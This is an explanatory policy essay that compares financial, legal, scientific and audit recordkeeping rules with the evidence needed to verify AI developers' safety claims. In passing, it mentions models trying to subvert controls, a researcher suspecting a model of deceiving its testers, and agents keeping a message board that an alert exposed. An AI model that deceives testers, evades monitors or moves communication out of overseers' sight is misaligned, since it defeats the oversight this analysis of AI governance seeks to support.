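The SEC requires US brokers to keep all communications they send or receive about their "business as such", including internal ones. *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR site, sets a minimum of three years. An electronic archive must either prevent messages from being erased or overwritten, or keep a time-stamped record of every change so that the original can be recreated. Brokers must be able to produce any message immediately when a regulator asks.

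In securities supervision, the firm bears almost the whole burden. If a trader discusses a deal on WhatsApp and the firm doesn't keep the messages, the firm has broken the recordkeeping rule. The regulator has to show that business messages existed and that the firm failed to keep them, but not what they said or that anyone lost money. Unlike an auditor, the firm can't make up for the missing records with other evidence that the deal was honest.

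The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, began a crackdown on these "off-channel" messages in December 2021. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and \$2.3 billion in penalties, or about \$24 million per action. The CFTC imposed another \$1.237 billion on 27 institutions, according to FX News Group's *CFTC imposes \$30M fine on Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce*. Together these penalties come to about \$3.5 billion, compared with nearly \$3.6 billion in Compliance Week's (2024) table of cases.

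The SEC has since turned against the campaign. In January 2025 it settled with several firms on much easier terms, though it later refused to ease the earlier settlements to match (Cook and Ruppert, *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*). In April 2026, under new leadership, it wrote that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and reflected a misinterpretation of the law. Its July agenda included a proposal to clarify what "business as such" covers (Proskauer, *SEC 2026 Agenda*, 2026). On November 30 it told the White House that it might soon propose lighter record-keeping duties for investment advisers, who are covered by a separate rule (Corso, *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, 2026).

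Brokers still have to follow the existing rule, and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, has continued to fine firms that break it. In June 2025 it fined Velox Clearing \$1.3 million after a routine examination found that the chief executive and senior staff had done client business over WeChat, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The firm had failed to keep more than 10,000 messages, and nobody had acted when its compliance staff raised the problem. The SEC imposed a separate \$500,000 penalty, so it has not entirely stopped pursuing such cases.

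The SEC's argument about harm is partly circular, because a regulator that can't read a message can't tell whether it hid harm. But the penalties were very large for violations that had not visibly hurt anyone.

If the brokers' rule had covered OpenAI and Epoch AI when OpenAI promised not to train on the FrontierMath problems, both would have had to keep for three years any email, text or Slack message about the promise. Those messages might have shown who made the promise, what it covered and whether anyone told the people who assembled OpenAI's training data about it.

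However, the rule would have preserved nothing if the two sides only spoke. It covers recordings of phone calls only where a separate law requires certain derivatives dealers to keep them. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, by the securities industry lobby group SIFMA, argues that the rule's original drafters deliberately left out oral communications.

### What courts may infer from Google's deleted chats

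Most companies have no general duty to keep their messages. For federal lawsuits, the duty begins when a company should reasonably expect litigation, and it covers only material relevant to the case. Google's handling of its internal chats shows what can happen when a company fails to meet this duty.

Google typically deleted chats after 24 hours, according to Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. When Epic Games and others sued over the Play Store, about 360 employees were told to preserve evidence. Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences* recounts that Google could have saved all their chats automatically but let each employee decide which ones to keep. The Justice Department (2023) argued in a separate case that even employees who tried to comply could lose evidence, because turning on chat history partway through a conversation saved only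 the messages that followed.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a judge can do when a company loses electronic evidence. If the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence, nothing can replace it, and the loss has hurt the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can presume that lost messages were unfavourable, or tell jurors that they may or must presume this, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. The side asking for the presumption generally has to prove that intent. Missing records therefore carry much less legal risk for an ordinary company than for a broker.

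In the Play Store case, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google "fell strikingly short" of its duty. Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, quotes Donato as calling for a "permissive" inference, meaning jurors could choose whether to assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. Legal Dive reports instead that he told them to assume this. Although Edelman is a critic of Google, a quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase. The jury ruled against Google that December, but nobody can say how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

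In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid a paper trail in the government's case about its search engine. He did not sanction the company because he could find it liable without presuming anything about its employees' chats, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. But he warned that a company that leaves its employees to preserve evidence "does so at its own peril".

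A judge who can't tell whether evidence was lost deliberately may leave the question to the jury. Sidley's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* describes a 2022 case in which an automatic process deleted evidence that BrandTotal should have kept. The judge found the company at least negligent. Jurors could hold the loss against BrandTotal only if they decided it was intentional, but the company had to pay 75% of what Meta spent on raising the matter.

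The same questions would arise if Epoch sued OpenAI for training on FrontierMath and OpenAI no longer had its training-data logs. A court would probably infer nothing if OpenAI had deleted them under a routine schedule before it had any reason to expect a dispute. But if staff had deleted them after a letter from Epoch's lawyers, to hide what they showed, a judge could tell jurors to presume that OpenAI had broken its promise. The rule wouldn't cover the promise itself if nobody wrote it down, because there was never a record to preserve. A clear warning can decide such a case. After fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, it would struggle to describe any later deletion as routine.

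### Laboratory notebooks and raw data

The rules for catching scientific misconduct are less strict than those for safety tests. The US Department of Health and Human Services' rule on research misconduct covers work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. A university that accuses a researcher of inventing or falsifying data has to prove it. Missing records can help prove the case, but in fewer situations under a revision that universities had to follow from January 2026.

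| What the researcher did | Evidence of misconduct under the 2005 rule? | Under the current rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed records after learning of the allegation | Could be | Yes, if deliberate |
| Destroyed records before any allegation | Could be | No |
| Never kept records they could have kept | Could be | No |
| Claims to have the records but refuses to hand them over | Could be | Yes |

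Under the 2005 version, the university also had to show that the researcher had been at least reckless and had departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. Even so, the current rule is much more lenient toward a researcher who never kept a proper notebook.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is stricter about laboratory safety studies of products such as drugs and food additives. It adopted its rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, after its inspectors found serious problems, including fraud, in animal studies. Laboratories must keep the raw data, meaning the original notes and measurements needed to reconstruct the study. Staff must sign and date handwritten entries in ink on the day they make them. A correction must leave the original entry legible and give a reason for the change.

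Each laboratory also needs a quality assurance unit that is independent of the people running the study. The unit inspects work in progress and checks the final report against the raw data. It keeps a schedule of every study at the laboratory, which makes it harder to quietly drop a study that went badly.

FDA inspectors can examine and copy a laboratory's raw data. If the laboratory refuses to let them in, the FDA will not consider the study as support for approving a product, but the company may still have to submit the results, even if they are unfavorable. If the FDA disqualifies a laboratory for serious violations, it can presume that the laboratory's studies are unacceptable. A company that relies on one of those studies may then have to show that the violations did not affect the study.

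These two approaches would treat an employee interview very differently. In the hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo Research that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two weeks, and no usable logs survive. Under the current misconduct rule, the missing logs would count against OpenAI only if it had deliberately destroyed them after hearing of the allegation, or had claimed to have them and refused to hand them over. But the engineer's account would become a record, because investigators have to record and transcribe their interviews and let each witness correct the transcript.

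Under the FDA's approach, OpenAI would have to support any claim that no model had tried to subvert its controls in those two weeks with the raw logs. Without them, the claim would not count, even if the engineer was mistaken. Apollo's attestation rule instead requires confirmation of the engineer's claim. Both rules are reasonable, but a company's safety claims call for something closer to the FDA's, because the company decides which logs to keep.

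### What an internal audit function would add

A laboratory's quality assurance unit checks records long before an inspector arrives. Listed companies usually have internal auditors who do similar work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes internal auditors for AI developers too. Internal auditors report directly to the board, so bad news does not have to go through the managers whose work they check. In principle, they can see any internal information.

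This would help directors who, like OpenAI's in 2022 and 2023, do not always know what to ask for. Internal auditors list everything in the organisation that they could examine, rank the items by risk and propose a plan for the board to approve. At Anthropic, such a list might have included the contractor platforms where the bioweapon filters were off for about a year. Sending each platform one request that the filters should block would probably have exposed the fault. The auditors would still have missed it if they had overlooked those platforms, as the company's risk assessors did.

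Gomez and colleagues divide the information that internal auditors need into four kinds. The table's last column applies them to a company's claim that it tested a model before staff could use it freely.

| Kind of information | Examples | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, organisation charts | The rule that requires testing, and who can waive it |
| Procedural | Internal reports, designs of controls | The test report, and how the block on early use was supposed to work |
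| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, test outputs | The dated results, and what testers say about exceptions |
| Technical | Logs, code, monitoring systems | Who opened a session with the model, and when |

An auditor with only structural and procedural information could confirm that the company had a sensible rule, but not that anyone followed it. Technical information is the most useful, but also the most dangerous if it leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different tiers of access, having them work in a sealed environment, or limiting how much sensitive material they can see and for how long.

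The pace of model releases also makes annual audits difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so each annual audit would have to cover three or more releases. Findings about a particular model go out of date quickly, while findings about governance, such as whether the board hears about safety incidents, last longer and cost less to obtain. An AI company could therefore audit its governance once a year and check its logs continuously.

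Internal auditors still work for the company, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors' independence may be hard to protect at a company dominated by its founder. One compromise is to employ a chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. Internal audit would not replace outside verification, but it would give outside evaluators better records, including a dated list of problems that managers knew about.

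Internal auditors sometimes find problems that outside auditors miss. In 2002 a team led by Cynthia Cooper at the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered \$3.8 billion of false accounting. WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

### Objections to the comparison

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. AI evaluators have no equivalent rules, so an evaluator could document every step of a worthless test. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessments as being at an early stage and warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise.

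That is a good reason not to treat a complete file as proof of safety, but a weak reason not to keep one. AS 1215 requires more documentation where the work involves more judgement, as with accounting estimates. By the same logic, evaluators with unsettled methods should write down more than financial auditors do, so that others can find their mistakes. The requirement that an experienced outsider be able to follow the file is harder to meet, since few people outside the developers know enough about training a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to check the work of AI auditors, and it would have to hire from the same small group.

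Many audited companies besides WorldCom have failed. Global Relay's *PCAOB AS 1215* mentions a report that faulted an audit firm for leaving depositors and investors unaware of banks' deficient record-keeping and troubled risk management. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still a poor result for a profession with such detailed rules. The inspectors could calculate that figure only because they had the auditors' files, and nobody could calculate a comparable one for AI evaluations.

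Keeping more records also gives thieves more to steal and opponents in court more to demand. The Investment Adviser Association's *SEC Should Adapt Recordkeeping Rules for 21st Century* warns that retention rules could increase exposure and harm investors if regulators ignore the risks. An AI developer's archive might contain training methods, users' conversations and instructions for defeating a safeguard. The older fields separate the duty to keep a record from the duty to publish it, and let firms destroy most records after a few years. An AI company could do the same, though its archive would need much better security than a broker's old emails.

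The association also complains that advisers could not realistically avoid every violation, because a single stray text message counted as one. It wants protection for firms with a reasonably designed system. This would suit AI companies better than strict liability for every message, but it would work badly for the logs of who used a model and when, because software can record these completely and even a one-hour gap may leave out important evidence.

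The most serious drawback of a rule meant to improve the evidence may be that it makes people less candid, which could leave less evidence. People write more carefully when they know that a lawyer might one day read their messages. According to Edelman, Google employees discussed which subjects to raise where, and the company labelled sensitive material "privileged and confidential" to keep it out of court. An AI researcher who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers might mention it only over lunch if a Slack message could end up in a lawsuit.

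Existing rules reduce this problem by exempting some material from retention or inspection. Auditors need not keep records of preliminary views based on incomplete information. FDA inspectors can copy a laboratory's raw data but not its quality assurance unit's findings about problems, so the unit can criticise a study bluntly. The FDA can instead ask managers to certify that the unit carries out its inspections and follows them up. An AI company could similarly keep test results, access logs and the reasons for decisions without keeping records of early discussions.

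That line would sometimes be hard to draw. When an alert revealed the agents' message board in June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. This was a safety decision, and a good rule would require a record of it, even though the staff may have thought of it as a quick exchange between colleagues.

### What interviews reveal

Documents can mislead because they often describe how things are supposed to work. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce's policies generally prohibited staff from using unapproved messaging apps. According to FX News Group, some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing those policies used such apps themselves. An outsider who read only the policies would have been misled, while a trader might have quickly explained the real practice.

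Interviews can also reveal that a record is missing or explain why one looks odd. WorldCom's ledgers contained large transfers labelled "prepaid capacity", which Cooper's team did not understand. When they asked an accounting manager who had made some of the entries for the supporting documents, she said she had none.

This is compatible with the auditors' rule on oral explanations, which concerns whether auditors can prove they did their own work. A different PCAOB standard, AS 1105, covers what a client's staff tell auditors. Auditors can and should ask questions, but the answers alone are not enough to conclude that a control worked. Apollo's rule that it must corroborate what employees say is therefore close to normal auditing practice.

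The main difference is that a company has much more to lose by refusing to confirm something to a financial auditor than to an AI research organization. Auditors require managers to put certain statements in writing. If managers refuse, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion, and will usually give no opinion or resign. A listed company needs audited accounts, so refusing would do it serious harm. If OpenAI refused to attest to whether its monitor was running, Apollo could report the refusal, but OpenAI could keep using and selling its models.
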